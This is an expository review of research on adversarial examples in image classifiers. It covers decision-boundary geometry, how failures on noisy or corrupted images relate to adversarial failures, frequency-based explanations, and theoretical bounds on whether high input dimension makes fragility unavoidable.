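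They trained small networks with different amounts of dropout, which randomly switches off units during training to prevent overfitting. In convolutional networks, the standard design for images, the amount of boundary around the training pictures was lowest at or slightly below the dropout rate that gave the best test accuracy, while the amount in the areas between classes generally rose with dropout. In fully connected networks, whose design does not account for how pixels are arranged, the pattern varied with the data and the training procedure.

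Burfitt and colleagues describe boundary volume in convolutional networks as inversely proportional to accuracy, a stronger claim than these results support. Their work suggests that a network with less boundary near its training images does better on new ones, but they didn't measure robust accuracy, so we don't know whether it also withstands larger perturbations. The count also depends on FGSM, which misses parts of the boundary where the gradient vanishes.

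### A flat boundary can still be too close

A toy example in Fawzi and colleagues' review shows that bending of the decision boundary can't be the whole cause of fragility. One class consists of images of a vertical stripe and the other of images of a horizontal stripe. Every pixel is also brighter by a tiny amount a in the vertical class and darker by a in the horizontal class.

A linear classifier can separate the two classes perfectly by adding up the pixel values and ignoring the stripes. Its boundary is flat, yet changing every pixel by slightly more than *a* crosses it. A more complex classifier that responds to the direction of the stripe can also separate the classes perfectly, and an attacker would have to redraw the stripe to fool it. The distance to the boundary therefore depends on which pattern the classifier uses, even though both classifiers have the same test accuracy on unaltered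 pictures.

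## Are failures on noisy images and adversarial failures the same failure?

Classifiers also fail on images that nobody designed to mislead them, such as photographs taken in fog or poor light. These errors seem less puzzling than adversarial examples because the image itself is degraded. But if both kinds of error have the same cause, people who build robust models could save a lot of work by using accuracy on corrupted images, which is easy to measure and requires no attack, to estimate accuracy on adversarial examples. Progress on either problem would also be progress on the other.

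### Measuring corruption accuracy

The standard tests are ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). Both tests apply 15 kinds of corruption to the ordinary test images, each at five levels of severity. The corruptions fall into four families: noise, blur, weather, and digital effects such as JPEG compression. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on these corruptions because the tests are meant to measure how well a network performs on changes it wasn't trained on.

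The usual score for ImageNet-C is the mean corruption error, or mCE. For each of the 15 corruptions, it divides the sum of a network's error rates at the five severities by the same sum for AlexNet. The mCE is the average of these ratios, times 100, so AlexNet scores 100 and lower is better.

In 2019, a standard ResNet-50 scored 76.7 for errors on corrupted images, on a scale where AlexNet scores 100. Much of that improvement came from being a better classifier in general, since ResNet-50 made only 55% as many errors as AlexNet on clean images. When Hendrycks and Dietterich measured how much accuracy each network lost to corruption, they found almost no progress from AlexNet to ResNet.

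Scores have improved since, but the gap remains. *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports 66.5 for a ResNet-50 with a modern training recipe and 53.6 for ConvNeXt-base, a newer network. The paper's own method lowers the ConvNeXt-base score to 50.7. These are mid-sized networks, so the figures are not records. Without that method, ConvNeXt-base makes about 37% as many errors as AlexNet on clean images and 54% as many on corrupted ones.

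Scores from different papers are not always comparable. The public ImageNet-C files are JPEGs, so every picture has also been compressed. Ford and colleagues took a network trained on noisy pictures and tested it with the most severe Gaussian noise. It got 57% right when they added the noise themselves but only 10% on the downloaded files, although a person can hardly see the difference between the two versions.

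### What an error rate in noise implies

Ford and colleagues argue that the errors random noise sometimes causes lie in the same region as the errors an attack finds close to the image, and that the edge of this region is nearly flat. This is a claim about the shape of the error set. Both kinds of error belong to that set by definition, because it contains every error.

Suppose the edge is exactly flat, so that the errors near a picture fill everything beyond a plane at distance d. Such a region is a half-space. Now add Gaussian noise, which shifts every pixel value by an independent random amount with standard deviation σ. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the plane matters. That part is a single random number with standard deviation σ, however many pixels there are, and the noisy picture is an error if the number exceeds d. If Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal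 variable falls below t, the error rate μ is

μ = Φ(−d/σ), which gives d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ).

If the noise has σ = 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 25 of the 255 brightness steps, and a network misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies, then the nearest error is 0.23 away, because Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33. With n pixel values, the typical length of the noise is σ√n. For the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, that is 5.54, or about 24 times the distance to the error. In three dimensions it would be only 0.17. Even a low error rate on noisy images therefore implies an adversarial example when the input has many dimensions.

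The formula also shows that cutting the error rate on noisy copies from 1% to 0.01% increases the distance to the nearest error only from 0.23 to 0.37. A distance of 0.5, the usual L2 limit for CIFAR-10, would require the network to misclassify no more than about three noisy copies in ten million.

Ford and colleagues compared the formula with real CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test picture, they found the noise level σ at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, and they used PGD to estimate the distance to the nearest error. Most results lay close to the predicted line. For example, an ordinary network misclassified about 1.7% of the noisy copies of one CIFAR-10 picture at σ = 0.05. The formula predicts that the nearest error is 0.11 away, and PGD found one 0.12 away.

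They also averaged many noisy copies that the network had misclassified. Averaging cancels most of the randomness and leaves what the errors have in common. The network misclassified the average too, although it was only 0.33 from the clean picture, compared with about 2.8 for a typical noisy copy. We would expect this if the noise errors lay in a single region that comes close to the clean picture.

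Each point in the comparison is a median over 50 pictures, so individual pictures may fit the line less well. The adversarially trained network was furthest from the line, with errors further away than its performance in noise implied.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) had already linked noise to the boundary in *Robustness of classifiers*, where they proved the square-root rules for random noise and for attacks restricted to m random dimensions. Across four networks, the distance they measured for restricted attacks averaged 1.00 to 1.10 times the predicted distance, even when m was a hundredth of n.

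Their proof requires the boundary to be very flat, and even flatter as m falls. For a single random direction in CIFAR-10's input space, the boundary's radius of curvature would have to be at least 15,000 times the distance to the boundary. The evidence for pure noise therefore comes more from measurements like Ford and colleagues' than from the theorem.

None of this explains why a network misclassifies 1% of noisy copies of an image, but it implies that an explanation of those errors would also explain much of why the decision boundary is so close to the image.

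### A theorem about noisy pictures

The half-space is an assumption that a classifier could violate. For example, it could correctly classify every copy within a distance of 5.7 from a CIFAR-10 picture and misclassify every copy further away. At σ = 0.1, it would misclassify about 1% of noisy copies, like the network in the example above, but its nearest error would be 5.7 from the clean picture instead of 0.23.

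The noisy copies themselves, however, typically can't be far from an error. If the noise lands in any set of errors E with probability μ, where μ is less than one half, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest point of E is at most −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ). The median equals this limit when E is a half-space. In the imaginary case, a typical noisy copy is 5.54 from the clean picture and so about 0.16 from an error, which is within the limit of 0.23.

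The best-known isoperimetric inequality is about fences: a disc encloses a given area with the shortest fence. For Gaussian noise, half-spaces take the place of discs. Of all the sets that the noise hits with probability μ, a half-space gains the least probability when it expands by a distance ε in every direction. For σ = 1, this means that

P(a noisy copy lies within ε of E) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε).

When ε is the median distance, the left side is one half. Since Φ(0) is also one half, Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε is at most zero, so ε is at most −Φ⁻¹(μ).

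The theorem assumes nothing about the network or its training, so no design can keep errors far from noisy pictures unless it also makes errors in noise extremely rare. Ford and colleagues took 1,000 noisy copies of each test picture and found that, for five networks, the median distances from noisy pictures to the nearest error were close to the theorem's limit. For CIFAR-10, adversarial training moved errors away from noisy pictures mainly by making errors in noise rarer. PGD tends to overestimate distances, so the true distances may be further below the limit than they appear.

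Training on noisy images doesn't make errors rare enough to prevent adversarial failures. One CIFAR-10 network trained with noise at σ = 0.15 classified 99.9% of noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test images. The link between failures on noisy images and adversarial failures is still useful to designers. Randomized smoothing, which takes a vote among the network's predictions on many noisy copies of an image, depends on it.

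### Each kind of robustness can improve alone

Measuring accuracy in noise could also be a quick way to check defences. Ford and colleagues tried this on several published ImageNet defences that had seemed robust only because they left PGD without a usable gradient. None of these defences improved accuracy in Gaussian noise, so the check would have caught all of them.

A defence that works would have failed the same check. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network resists small L-infinity changes, yet it classified only 78.2% of digits correctly in Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. Ford and colleagues explain that the adversarially trained network seems to apply a threshold to each pixel, treating it as black or white. This removes small changes but not large ones, and produces a boundary very unlike a plane.

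Hendrycks and Dietterich found the opposite with adversarial logit pairing, a defence that attackers had already got past but that still made a network's answers considerably more stable under slight everyday changes to an image. So either kind of robustness can improve without much improvement in the other, although robustness to noise and adversarial robustness usually go together on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

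### Fog and the Fourier view

Noise is only one family of corruptions. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) used CIFAR-10-C to compare several ways of training a network. The table gives percentage accuracy, averaged over the five severities. The last column is for a network whose input images first pass through a low-pass filter, which removes fine detail.

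| Corruption | Ordinary training | Trained on noise | Adversarially trained | Low-pass filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 94 | 87 | 92 |
| Glass blur | 57 | 80 | 80 | 88 |
| Shot noise | 68 | 92 | 83 | 74 |
| Impulse noise | 54 | 83 | 69 | 60 |
| Pixelation | 73 | 90 | 85 | 92 |
| JPEG compression | 80 | 91 | 85 | 84 |
| Motion blur | 81 | 77 | 80 | 86 |
| Defocus blur | 85 | 84 | 84 | 91 |
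| Snow | 85 | 88 | 83 | 87 |
| Contrast | 82 | 57 | 77 | 69 |
| Brightness | 95 | 92 | 87 | 90 |
| Fog | 90 | 72 | 73 | 82 |

Adversarial training makes networks much more accurate on images with noise, glass blur or pixelation, but less accurate on images with fog. This would be hard to explain if all the errors had a single cause.

Whether adversarial training specifically harms accuracy on pictures with altered contrast depends on which ordinary network is the baseline. One adversarially trained network lost 5 points on contrast, but it also scored 9 points lower on clean pictures, which is more than enough to account for that loss. Ford and colleagues' ordinary network did much better on contrast, averaging 92%, so their comparison gives a loss of 15 points. At the most severe level, their figures fell from 86% to 55%. For fog, both comparisons give a loss of about 17 points. Training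 on noise clearly lowers accuracy on both fog and contrast.

Even the fog result on ImageNet depends on whether the image files are compressed. Training on noise cut accuracy under the most severe fog from 51.0% to 39.6% when Ford and colleagues applied the fog themselves, but only from 42.9% to 40.3% on the compressed files.

Yin and colleagues explain the pattern by frequency. Any picture is a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies carry gradual changes in brightness, and high frequencies carry detail that changes from one pixel to the next. Natural pictures consist mostly of low frequencies. Gaussian noise is equally strong at all frequencies, so a larger share of its content is high-frequency than in a natural picture. Fog and contrast changes are mostly low-frequency. On this account, training on noise and adversarial training both teach a network to ignore high frequencies and depend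 more on low ones.

To test this, the team added single-frequency wave patterns of fixed strength to CIFAR-10 pictures. The ordinary network was very sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. The other two were much less sensitive to high frequencies but slightly more sensitive to the very lowest. When noise was confined to a narrow low-frequency band, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as either of the others.

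The filters are better evidence because they change the supposed cause directly. The low-pass filter raised accuracy on noise and blur and lowered it on fog and contrast, reproducing much of the pattern without any noise or adversarial examples in training. A high-pass filter, which removes gradual changes instead, lowered accuracy on every corruption, but much less on fog (from 90% to 88%) than on shot noise (from 68% to 54%).

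Frequency can't be the whole explanation. Yin and colleagues also made "fog noise", random noise with the same strength at each frequency as the fog corruption. If frequency were all that mattered, training on this noise should have protected a network against fog, but accuracy under the most severe fog fell from 74% to 46%. Yin and colleagues suspect that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies but not low ones, which carry most of the picture. The noise may also have been a poor imitation of fog, because it matched the strength of each wave but not the way the waves line up to form a bank of fog.

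Adversarial perturbations are not purely high-frequency either. PGD's perturbations were spread evenly over all frequencies when it attacked the ordinary network, but were mostly low-frequency, like natural images, when it attacked the adversarially trained one. An attacker can therefore find errors at frequencies that a filter does not remove, which helps to explain why JPEG compression failed as a defence.

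A network can also do well on corruptions without training on noise or adversarial examples. AutoAugment, a mixture of image transformations that its developers tuned only for clean accuracy, raised average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 77% to 86%, while adversarial training reached 81%. Yin and colleagues had removed AutoAugment's brightness and contrast changes so that training wouldn't overlap with the test corruptions.

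### Are the two kinds of robustness independent?

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019) make the strongest claim against a common cause. In *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, they conclude that the two kinds of robustness are independent. They used ImageNet pictures in five broad classes, such as birds and dogs, and measured robustness to each change by dividing a network's accuracy on the changed images by its accuracy on the unaltered ones.

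Laugros and colleagues first looked for groups of image changes in which training on one change also helps with the others. Three kinds of noise formed one group. An ordinary network scored 0.79 to 0.87 on them, and after training on any one, it scored at least 0.96 on all three. Four kinds of blur formed another group, although Hendrycks and Dietterich cite earlier work in which training on one blur did not help with others. Laugros and colleagues found no such overlap among the remaining changes, and kept one noise and one blur for their final set of ten. The other eight include rotation, shifts in position, upside-down pictures and blocked-out patches.

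That choice makes sense for a broad test of robustness, but it also makes independence easier to find. Gaussian noise, the change most closely linked to adversarial errors, is only one of the ten, so adversarial training could help a lot with noise and barely alter the total. The result is evidence against a common cause for all everyday failures, but it doesn't contradict the half-space calculation.

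A control experiment by Stevinson and colleagues also separates the two failures. They trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a bottleneck, a narrow layer just before the output, to force features to overlap. They were testing whether a narrow bottleneck makes a network fragile simply by reducing its capacity. From the widest bottleneck to the narrowest, clean accuracy fell from 89.1% to 57.6% and corruption accuracy from 77.2% to 50.2%, but accuracy under PGD with an L-infinity limit of 2/255 fell only from 13.8% to 11.5%. They conclude that adversarial fragility is not a general effect of low capacity.

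This is weaker evidence than it seems. Accuracy under attack was already so low that it could not fall much further. Corruption accuracy stayed at about 87% of clean accuracy throughout, so the bottleneck made the networks worse classifiers without making them more sensitive to corruption. The corruption figure is also an average over all 15 kinds of corruption, which could hide a closer relation between noise and adversarial errors.

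### Inside the network, and beyond corruptions

Yang and colleagues looked for the source of corruption errors inside a network. They call a feature robust if it changes little when the image is corrupted, relative to how much the image itself changes. In a ResNet-18, the share of robust features fell from layer to layer under both Gaussian noise and fog.

They then ranked the channels in the network's first stage by stability, switched off either the more stable or the less stable half, and retrained a final layer on clean pictures. The network lost less accuracy under all 15 corruptions when it kept the more stable half. Based on this result, their training method replaces less stable channels with altered copies of stable ones early in training. For a standard ResNet-50, it lowered the mCE from 76.7 to 72.4, but clean accuracy also fell, from 75.7% to 74.5%.

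The decline with depth appears under both noise and fog, so it can't explain why adversarial training helps with noise and hurts with fog. The channel rankings may be more informative, because Yang and colleagues rank the channels separately for each corruption, and the channels that are stable under noise need not be the ones that are stable under fog. If the Fourier view is right, they should often differ, since a channel that smooths out fine detail resists noise but not fog. Comparing the rankings with each other, and with a ranking under adversarial perturbations, would test fairly directly which failures share a mechanism.

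Adversarial perturbations can also affect how well a network handles changes other than corruptions. Suppose that most waterbirds in a training set appear in front of water. A network may learn to recognise the water, and then fail on a duck standing in a field. Earlier research found that adversarial training can make this problem worse. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) shows that it can make the problem either worse or better.

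They studied a linear classifier with two features, one that always matches the label (the bird) and one that usually does (the background). They trained it on clean data, perturbed the data to mislead it, and trained a second classifier on the perturbed data. When the background matched the label only moderately often, L-infinity perturbations made the second classifier depend less on it. When the background matched almost always, they had this effect only if the bird was easier to tell apart than the background. The data were all artificial, so the experiments don't show how often each case occurs in photographs. But they show that the same kind of perturbation can help or hurt depending on which features are easy to learn, much as Yin and colleagues found for high and low frequencies.

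### Which corruptions share a cause with adversarial errors

Of the non-adversarial failures, those on noisy images have by far the best claim to being the same failure as adversarial ones. The error rate in noise predicts the distance to the decision boundary, at least roughly, and on CIFAR-10, training on noise and adversarial training each improve both measures. The MNIST network is an exception, but an understandable one, because it relies on thresholding, which suits images that are almost entirely black and white.

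Failures on images altered by glass blur, pixelation or JPEG compression probably share part of their cause with adversarial failures. Adversarial training and a filter that removes fine detail both help with all three corruptions, which suggests that ordinary networks depend too much on fine detail. The half-space calculation doesn't cover these corruptions, though, because they change an image systematically rather than in random directions.

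Failure on fog seems to be separate from adversarial failure, since the training that moves the decision boundary away from clean images makes it worse. Failure on contrast changes is probably separate too, because networks trained on noise handle them so badly, but the evidence from adversarial training is mixed. For motion blur, defocus blur and snow, adversarial training makes too little difference to show whether the failures are the same. Brightness changes cause ordinary networks so little trouble that there is hardly a failure to explain.

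Average accuracy over all 15 corruptions mixes these cases together, so it is a poor substitute for robust accuracy. Accuracy under Gaussian noise is a better substitute, provided that someone also runs a strong attack.

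## Does high input dimension make fragility unavoidable?

Even a low error rate in noise implies a nearby adversarial example, but only because pictures have thousands of pixel values. Perhaps, then, any classifier with so many inputs must have errors close to almost every picture. If so, better training could do little to help, and builders would have to use smaller pictures or accept the errors.

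### Small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues gave the simplest argument for this. Take a classifier with a linear score w·x, where w holds one weight per pixel value, and let an attacker change each value by at most ε. The most damaging choice raises every value with a positive weight by ε and lowers every value with a negative weight by ε. The score then rises by

ε · (|w_1| + … + |w_n|) = ε||w||₁ = ε · m · n,

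where n is the number of values and m is the average size of a weight. The limit ε stays the same for larger pictures, but the effect on the score grows with n.

Suppose every weight has size 0.01 and ε is 8/255. The score then shifts by 0.96 for a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 values, and by 47 for a 224 × 224 colour photograph, which has 150,528. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and would typically move the CIFAR-10 score by only 0.017.

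A deep network has no single list of weights, so Goodfellow and colleagues used the gradient of the loss instead:

x' = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss at x).

This one-step attack is called FGSM. For a linear two-class model, the step is the worst possible change. It also worked on deep networks, which "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" took as evidence that these networks behave almost linearly. With ε = 0.25 and pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, one MNIST network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. That is a large change, but people can still read the digits because nearly every pixel starts out black or white.

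Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that the score of the unaltered picture grows with n, just as the perturbation's effect does. If the weights and pixels keep the same distribution, the perturbation's share of the score stays constant. To test this, they trained linear classifiers to tell 3s from 7s at 28 × 28 pixels and at 200 × 200. Both had an error rate of 2.7%. Making them misclassify 99% of digits took perturbations with L2 norms of 4.6 and 31 respectively, which is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases.

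Tanay and Griffin also built a 10,000-pixel task on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The left half of each picture is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The classifier learned to ignore the noise, so an attacker has to turn the right half grey to reach the boundary, which would make the picture ambiguous to a person too. High dimension and linearity together are therefore not enough to make a classifier fragile. They don't think high dimension is necessary for a close boundary either, since their own explanation, a boundary that tilts towards the data, also works in two dimensions. In two dimensions, though, random noise would often push a picture across such a boundary.

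High input dimension lets a classifier be accurate while using a very weak signal. For example, a faint difference in brightness, like the one in the striped pictures, might make every value 0.005 brighter than mid-grey on average in one class and 0.005 darker in the other, with independent noise of standard deviation 0.1. Averaging 12 values identifies the class only 57% of the time, but averaging 3,072 values does so 99.7% of the time. Yet shifting every value towards the other class by just over 0.005, or 1.3 of the 255 brightness steps, changes the answer for a typical picture. In Tanay and Griffin's task, the black or white half gave the classifier a much stronger signal.

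### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

A more general argument starts from concentration of measure. In many high-dimensional spaces, almost every point lies close to any set that contains at least half of the space. On an ordinary globe of radius 1, the northern hemisphere and the points within 0.1 of it make up 55% of the surface. On a sphere in 3,072 dimensions, they make up all but about one part in 70 million. If a classifier gives one label to half of such a sphere, nearly all the remaining points are within 0.1 of a point with that label.

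*Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studies this effect with a task in which each input is a random point on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. The classifier has to tell which sphere the point is on. Measuring the distance from the centre solves the task perfectly, and a boundary halfway between the spheres would be 0.15 from every point.

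"Adversarial Spheres" trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points to tell which of two concentric spheres a point came from. The network made no errors on 20 million test points. The paper then searched for errors with a PGD attack that kept each point on its original sphere, so that the correct label could not change. Starting from a random point on the inner sphere, the nearest error the attack found was 0.18 away on average, while the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart. In tests with fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors.

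Gilmer and colleagues then proved a limit that holds for any classifier. If it misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n.

The proof resembles the one for Gaussian noise but uses a cap of the sphere instead of the half-space. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% limits the distance to about 0.10. Doubling that distance would require an error rate of about one in 600,000. Sixty trained networks of three designs all came close to the limit, so their boundaries were about as good as their error rates allowed.

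The limit doesn't make errors unavoidable, because it doesn't apply to a classifier with no errors. A simpler network, whose boundary is always an ellipsoid, learned a perfect boundary when it trained on new points at every step. When it trained on only a million points, its boundary cut through one of the spheres along most of the 500 axes. The errors along different axes cancelled out at a typical point, so this network also classified 20 million test points without a mistake. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) constructs a robust classifier in a different way, using the fact that two random points on the outer sphere are almost always further apart than two on the inner one.

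Even handwritten digits are spread much less uniformly than points on a sphere. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical error set that contains 1% of MNIST digits but is 6.59 away from the average digit. A real network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors only 1.3 away. The network's error rate on clean digits therefore didn't force its errors to be so close.

### Bounds for every classifier

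Gilmer and colleagues' limit applies only to classifiers that make some errors on unaltered inputs. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) separates results like this from bounds that apply even to classifiers that make no such errors.

One such bound comes from Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* They treat a picture as a point in a cube, with each of its n values between 0 and 1. Their main assumption is that the probability density of each class never exceeds some limit U. A class of completely random pixels covers the cube evenly and has U = 1. Now take any classifier, and any class whose label covers at most half of the cube. For a random picture from that class, the probability that the classifier gets it wrong or that an L2 change of at most ε leads to a wrong label is at least

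1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε).

The published theorem has 2π in the exponent, an error that later work corrected from the original proof.

For pictures made of random pixels, the formula guarantees that at least 99.3% are within a distance of 1 of a misclassified picture. That distance is tiny in CIFAR-10's cube, where opposite corners are 55 apart. But if a class uses only half the range of each pixel value, its density reaches at least 2^3072, and the formula guarantees nothing until the distance reaches about 26, far above the usual limit of 0.5. For L-infinity changes of 8/255, the formula guarantees nothing even for random pixels.

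*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) instead assumes that images come from a smooth generator, which turns d random numbers, each from a normal distribution, into an image. If the numbers change by a distance r, the image changes by at most L · r. For any classifier that assigns each label to at most half of the images, at least 83% of images are then within 2L of an image with a different label. If L is 1 and the typical image has length √d, the distance 2L is 20% of an image's length when d is 100, but only 2% when d is 10,000. The relevant dimension is d, which can be much smaller than the number of pixels. The same assumptions imply that two accurate classifiers share many of their adversarial perturbations, which would help explain why adversarial examples transfer between models.

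Both bounds apply to any rule for labelling pictures, including the correct one, and neither requires the correct label to stay the same. If photographs met the bounds' assumptions, most would therefore be very close to photographs that really belonged to another class.

### Do photographs meet the assumptions?

Shafahi and colleagues doubted that dimension alone was the cause. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a b × b block of identical pixels, and proved that the L2 change at which every possible classifier can be fooled grows by exactly b. The L2 norm of the image grows by the same factor, so the enlargement has no fundamental effect on fragility. Ordinary networks still became easier to fool on the larger digits, which the researchers attributed to weak training. Adversarially trained networks followed the predicted scaling.

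Shafahi and colleagues also compared 56 × 56 images of digits with CIFAR-10. The two tasks have almost the same dimension (3,136 and 3,072) and ten classes each, but CIFAR-10 networks were much more fragile, with or without adversarial training. They suggest this is because CIFAR-10 classes are more complex and less concentrated.

But enlarging an image of a digit adds no detail, whereas a higher-resolution photograph contains more. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) therefore started with large images and shrank them. The three datasets were photographs of vegetable seeds (VegSeed), photographs of food (Food-30) and AI-generated images (ResynthDB), for which the task is to identify the generator. Combining these datasets with four image sizes, four architectures and four training or defence methods gave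 192 networks.

They first estimated how much of the space a class fills by fitting the smallest box they could around its pictures, aligned with the directions in which the pictures vary. They wrote the box's volume as e^(−λn), so a higher λ means a more localized class. For seeds, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 × 96. With λ at 0.80, Shafahi and colleagues' bound gives no guarantee unless the typical change to each value is at least about half the full brightness range.

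The exact values of λ are uncertain. Images at 96 × 96 have 27,648 dimensions, so the team made at least 30,000 pictures per class by flipping, cropping and otherwise altering a few hundred originals. Using altered copies can make the box look thinner than the real class. But the conclusion doesn't depend on precise values, because almost any localization makes the bound useless at the sizes that matter.

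Yet the larger pictures were easier to attack. For each network, the team found the mean squared change enough to fool it on 90% of the pictures it had classified correctly. The table converts their results for the most robust network at each size into the typical change per value, in brightness steps out of 255, and the total L2 length of the change.

| Collection | Change per value, 64 × 64 | Change per value, 400 × 400 | L2 length, 64 × 64 | L2 length, 400 × 400 |
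|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 6.6 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food-30 | 4.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | 2.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

"Easier" here means a smaller change per value. The total length of the perturbation grew in every collection, but by much less than the length of the pictures, which grew by a factor of 6.25. On average, the perturbation needed to force a particular wrong label was less than twice as long as the one needed to cause any error.

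One of the four architectures, built on the pretrained network CLIP, always resizes its input to 224 × 224, so larger pictures don't increase the number of inputs to the network. Yet for seeds, even without a defence, the mean squared change needed to fool it fell about tenfold from the smallest pictures to the largest. Part of the trend may therefore come from the attacker's freedom to make finer changes, rather than from the number of inputs to the network. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether geometry, the data or the networks are responsible.

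### When a robust classifier exists

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, asked which data allow a robust classifier. They proved that if a classifier is correct everywhere within distance ε of a picture, for all but a fraction δ of pictures, then at least one class must have at least 1 − δ of its probability in a set of volume at most C · e^(−nε), where n is the input dimension and C is a constant. This concentration in a small volume, called localization, is therefore necessary for robustness.

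Localization alone doesn't guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because two classes could be localized in the same place. Pal and colleagues prove that one exists if the classes are also separated by more than about 2ε, except for small overlaps. This classifier gives each class its own small region plus a border of width ε. In one of their examples, the first class is packed around a pole of a high-dimensional sphere and the second is spread evenly over the rest. A flat boundary separates them robustly, however many dimensions the sphere has.

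The seed, food and generator collections appear to meet the localization condition, but nobody has shown that they meet the separation condition, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues say is generally intractable to check. Even if they meet both conditions, the proof gives no practical way to find the robust classifier from a limited number of photographs.

### Why tests with random noise miss the problem

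High dimension does explain well how a classifier can seem stable and still be fragile. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, consider a flat boundary at distance ε from a picture and a random change drawn evenly from a ball of radius δ around it. The probability that the change crosses the boundary is at most

½ · (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2).

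For a CIFAR-10 picture and a ball with ten times the radius of the shortest adversarial perturbation, this is about one in ten million.

In a second model, Sutton and colleagues drew two classes from balls of radius 1 whose centres are only 0.1 apart, with a flat boundary halfway between. In a few dimensions, the balls would overlap almost completely and the classifier would do little better than chance. In 3,072 dimensions, with points spread evenly through each ball, it is right at least 98.9% of the time, although a typical point is only about 0.05 from the boundary. Training for clean accuracy therefore does almost nothing to favour a wider margin.

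They tested real networks by finding an adversarial perturbation for each picture and then trying 2,000 random changes, up to a set multiple of the perturbation's length. With a multiple of two, only 0.17% of the vulnerable CIFAR-10 test pictures had any random change that caused an error. With a multiple of ten, the figure was 41% on CIFAR-10 but only 2.5% on ImageNet for a ResNet-50, which the attack had fooled on 94% of pictures.

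The 41% is far more than a flat boundary would produce. The boundary may bend towards the pictures, or the attack may have missed the shortest perturbations. If the shortest perturbations were half as long as the ones the attack found, about six of the 2,000 random changes would cross a flat boundary.

Training with random noise is a correspondingly inefficient way to make a network robust. Goodfellow and colleagues added random changes of ±ε to each pixel during training, and FGSM still fooled the network on 86.2% of digits, compared with 17.9% after adversarial training. Sutton and colleagues found little benefit from larger noise either. But Ford and colleagues found that training with noise moved the boundary outwards, so the benefit may depend on the amount of noise and on how one measures robustness.

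### Using too few directions

If robust classifiers can exist, networks may be fragile because of what they learn. *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility* (Gao, Lu and colleagues, 2024; ICLR 2026) compares a network with the best possible classifier on the same data. The data are d random points in d dimensions, each with its own label and with coordinates drawn from a standard normal distribution. The network must output exactly 1 for a point's own label and exactly 0 for every other label.

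Any two of these points are almost certainly at least about √(2d) apart. A classifier that picks the nearest stored point can therefore withstand any change up to half that distance, which is 39 when d is 3,072. The network fails under a change whose size doesn't grow with d. The typical length of this change works out to about 2 in the construction Gao and colleagues use for their proof. The network's robustness is therefore 1/√d of the best possible, up to a constant factor.

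The reason is easiest to see for a linear network. For a label's score to be 0 on the other 3,071 points, it cannot depend on any direction that those points span. That leaves one direction, and a point of length 55 typically extends about 1 along it, so an attacker needs to change only that small part. Gao and colleagues call this feature compression, because the network bases its decision on a small part of the available information.

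The basic proof relies on strong conditions. It treats the network as linear, needs as many points and labels as there are dimensions, and requires scores of exactly 0 for the wrong labels, while an ordinary classifier only needs those scores to be lower than the correct label's. Later theorems in the same work cover deeper and nonlinear networks and many more points, and Gao and colleagues report that trained networks, including some for ImageNet, match the theory well. This is evidence that compression occurs outside the simple case, but calling it "the root cause" claims more than the theorem supports. A short version from March 2026 has a more cautious title, *Feature Compression May Be the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility*.

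### What human vision implies

A bound that holds for every classifier must also hold for people. Fawzi and colleagues therefore conclude that either small perturbations exist that would fool people, or no smooth generator with many random inputs can describe natural photographs.

Pal and colleagues take human robustness as a sign that natural images are localized. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018) also treats human vision as evidence against inevitability, though it notes that people make some errors. *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (2021) instead applies the bounds to human vision. Experiments can't easily settle the disagreement, since nobody can compute adversarial perturbations for human vision.

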